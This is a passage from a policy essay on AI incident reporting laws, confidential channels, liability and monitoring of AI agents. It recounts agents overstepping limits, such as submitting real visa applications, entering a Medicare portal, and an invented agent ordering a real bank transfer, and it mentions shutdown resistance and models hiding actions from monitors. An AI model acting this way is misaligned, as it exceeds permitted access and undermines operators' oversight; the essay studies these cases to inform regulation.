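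The framework is better for learning about new kinds of misbehaviour than for measuring how common they are. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often misalignment occurs. For example, OpenAI disclosed that 27 notes were altered but not how many it checked. The company also selects the cases, can delay details for legal or security reasons, and can abandon the policy at any time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

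### New demands from governments

The US government began asking for reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications during a test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and used that. It sent 20 incomplete applications between May and August, but the department processed none of them.

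The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created on 4 October, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no way to check compliance and no penalty. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by early February 2027.

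On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that are closer to what estimators need. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their two main definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company. By these definitions, the visa applications look like an incident, and an agent that found the real form but stopped before submitting it might be a near miss.

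The definitions leave out actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This helps risk modellers, who need separate models for misuse and for uninstructed actions. But they also need reports of misuse, which they would have to get through ordinary cybersecurity channels.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in June 2026, would make some incident reporting compulsory. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of the most capable models would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about events such as an attempt to resist shutdown, the theft of a model or the discovery of a dangerous ability. The department would have to notify leaders in Congress of the most serious incidents within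 48 hours. The bill would therefore cover many events that harmed nobody, although the department would set the exact thresholds.

Australia has also moved towards compulsory reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into four systems, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One is to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents, which could include misbehaviour by a model as well as cyberattacks, within fixed periods. The prime minister also announced a new AI safety regulator. The incident seems to have had minor privacy consequences, so a rule that covered only serious harm might have missed it too.

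Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in November the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, for at least the next 12 months. The article was published by a software company and relies on an unnamed official. It gives inconsistent dates for the task force's meeting and doesn't make clear how each agency would apply the advice. If it is accurate, the administration has moved in about five weeks from an approach like an ordinary regulator's to a more lenient one like NASA's.

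### Mandatory or confidential reporting

Mandatory reporting can provide data and also make companies more careful. Manufacturers supply about 90% of the reports in the main US database of medical device problems, mostly because the law requires it. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies improved their security.

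Companies take advantage of vague or narrow rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also stolen the key. When states closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers have denied that faults were related to safety, in one case before recalling cars for the same faults. A duty to report "significant" AI misbehaviour would invite similar arguments, so the law should list specific events, such as an agent gaining access to a system outside its task.

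The fines in the state laws may also be too small. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation. If the state discovered one in five unreported incidents, the company with the faulty network filter would face an expected fine of at most $200,000 for not reporting, while reporting would cost it $3 million. The fine would have to be $15 million for the expected fine to equal the cost of reporting. A company also risks its reputation if outsiders uncover the incident, as they did with the wiki, but that risk is small for events that leave no public trace.

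Voluntary reporting works by making it less risky to speak up. It also collects information that a legal duty rarely produces, such as why a tired engineer switched off an alarm. But Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete fiercely and share little technical information. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. And a system that depends on a close relationship between companies and the government could end up serving the companies.

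Removing names would also protect AI reporters less well than aviation reporters. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, so a report about a wrong altitude could have come from many of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a report of a thousand agents sharing a message board would identify the company to anyone who follows the news. AI researchers also need a different kind of protection than pilots do, because they fear losing their jobs rather than their licences. California bans retaliation against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but the ban may not protect someone who reports a minor near miss.

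It is also unclear who could fill NASA's role. The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department that helped write the October practices. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that politicians could alter or mute its findings. People reporting incidents might hesitate to give it their names. An independent investigator such as the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, would be a better model.

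Estimators would do best with both systems, run by different offices. Short mandatory reports would give them reasonably complete counts of near misses. Through a confidential channel, staff could explain the causes and point out what a company's official account had left out. If the same office ran both, staff would soon suspect that it was using their confidential accounts to punish them or their employer.

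### Overload, secrecy and liability

Near misses are so common that a duty to report them could overwhelm the regulator. AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in September 2026, which gives some idea of the scale. Spending half an hour on each of 20,000 cases would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. A regulator could afford that many staff, but half an hour isn't enough to investigate a case. It could instead ask for individual reports only when an agent had left its permitted environment, gained access it shouldn't have had or got past several safeguards. Companies could report the rest as quarterly totals for each type of event.

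Some reports would also help attackers, for example by describing a method that still gets past a company's safeguards. Wei and Heim distinguish this kind of security information, which can be dangerous to share, from information about safety hazards, which other companies need in order to learn. The regulator could receive the full report but leave the method out of the published version until the company had fixed the flaw. Estimators rarely need the method, but they do need to know that a safeguard failed, how often it had been tested and what happened next.

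Liability is a harder problem. A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak, and Hoefer observes that these details would be just as valuable to someone suing the company, so lawyers will advise staff to write as little as possible. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

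Victims could reasonably object if a company could escape responsibility by reporting an incident. The aviation system suggests a compromise in which the law stops regulators and courts from using the report as evidence but lets them act on evidence from other sources. The protection could exclude deliberate wrongdoing and serious harm. The US federal advice in November would protect companies less than this, because federal agencies can't stop a state or a private citizen from suing. The Australian government is considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by their models. The offence may deter carelessness, but without some protection for reports, it would also increase the legal risk of writing them.

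### Companies that would rather not look

A company can only report the incidents it discovers, so if it doesn't monitor its AI, it can comply with every reporting law and still have little to report. A strict law could therefore reduce the number of reports by discouraging companies from searching their logs for incidents.

Regulators can weaken this incentive by asking companies how much activity they searched. Suppose two companies each run agents for 10 million hours. Company A searches all its logs and reports 50 incidents, while Company B searches a tenth of its logs and reports 8. Dividing by the hours searched gives 5 incidents per million hours for Company A and 8 for Company B, so Company B has the higher rate even though its lower total makes it look safer.

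Incident counts also depend on how well each company searches its logs. To measure this, an auditor could secretly add 100 examples of misbehaviour to each company's logs and see how many its monitoring finds. If Company A finds 50 and Company B finds 80, their observed rates of 5 and 8 incidents per million hours both become 10 after correction. By this measure the companies are equally safe, although their original totals differed by a factor of six. The correction assumes that the planted examples are about as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful for a model that tries to hide what it does.

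Independent searches for incidents provide another check on companies' monitoring. The wiki researchers needed no access to OpenAI's systems, and websites that agents break into may keep records. California's law lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents. If outsiders report many incidents that a company missed, the regulator has evidence that the company's monitoring is poor. A duty to monitor would still be necessary, since outsiders can't see inside a company's network.

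### What a report needs to contain

A report written to inform the public may be useless to someone estimating risk. According to ITPro, OpenAI's reports will describe what happened, any harm, and how the company found the problem. That is a good start, but an estimator also needs to know which safeguards failed and how close the event came to serious harm. The form below covers the minimum an estimator needs and includes an invented example.

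| Field | Example | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Happened on 3 March, found on 20 March, reported on 24 March | Correcting recent totals for late reports |
| AI system and setting | Version 4 of the company's agent, in an ordinary internal task | Keeping models apart, and provoked tests apart from normal use |
| Instructions | Practise a refund on a copy of the payment system | Separating uninstructed actions from misuse |
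| What happened | The copy failed to load, so the agent found the real system and ordered a $400,000 transfer | Matching the event to the steps of a risk model |
| Number of events | One agent made four attempts, which count as one event | Avoiding double counting |
| Safeguards | Network block missing, company's alarm failed, bank's transfer limit worked | Updating the failure rate of each safeguard |
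| Actual harm | None | Counting minor harms by size |
| Harm that could have followed | Loss of $400,000, with a chance of about 5% because the bank's limit rarely fails | Weighting the near miss |
| How it was found | An engineer noticed it in old logs | Judging what the monitoring misses |

The company should give its reasons for the 5% and a range around it, so that the regulator can replace the figure with its own. It should also send a first report before it knows all the answers, then correct it later and keep the original. Article 73 and the bill in Congress both allow this. A company that couldn't do this would have to choose between reporting late and guessing at the cause.

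Individual incident reports can't show how much AI activity took place without an incident, so companies would need to send a separate quarterly report with the number of agent-hours or tasks of each type, the share they searched for incidents, and the results of any tests of their monitoring. Companies with no incidents should send one too. If a company searched a million agent-hours with monitoring that misses few incidents and found none, an estimator could rule out rates above about three per million hours at the 95% confidence level. If it searched only 10,000 hours and found none, the estimator could rule out only rates above about 300 per million.
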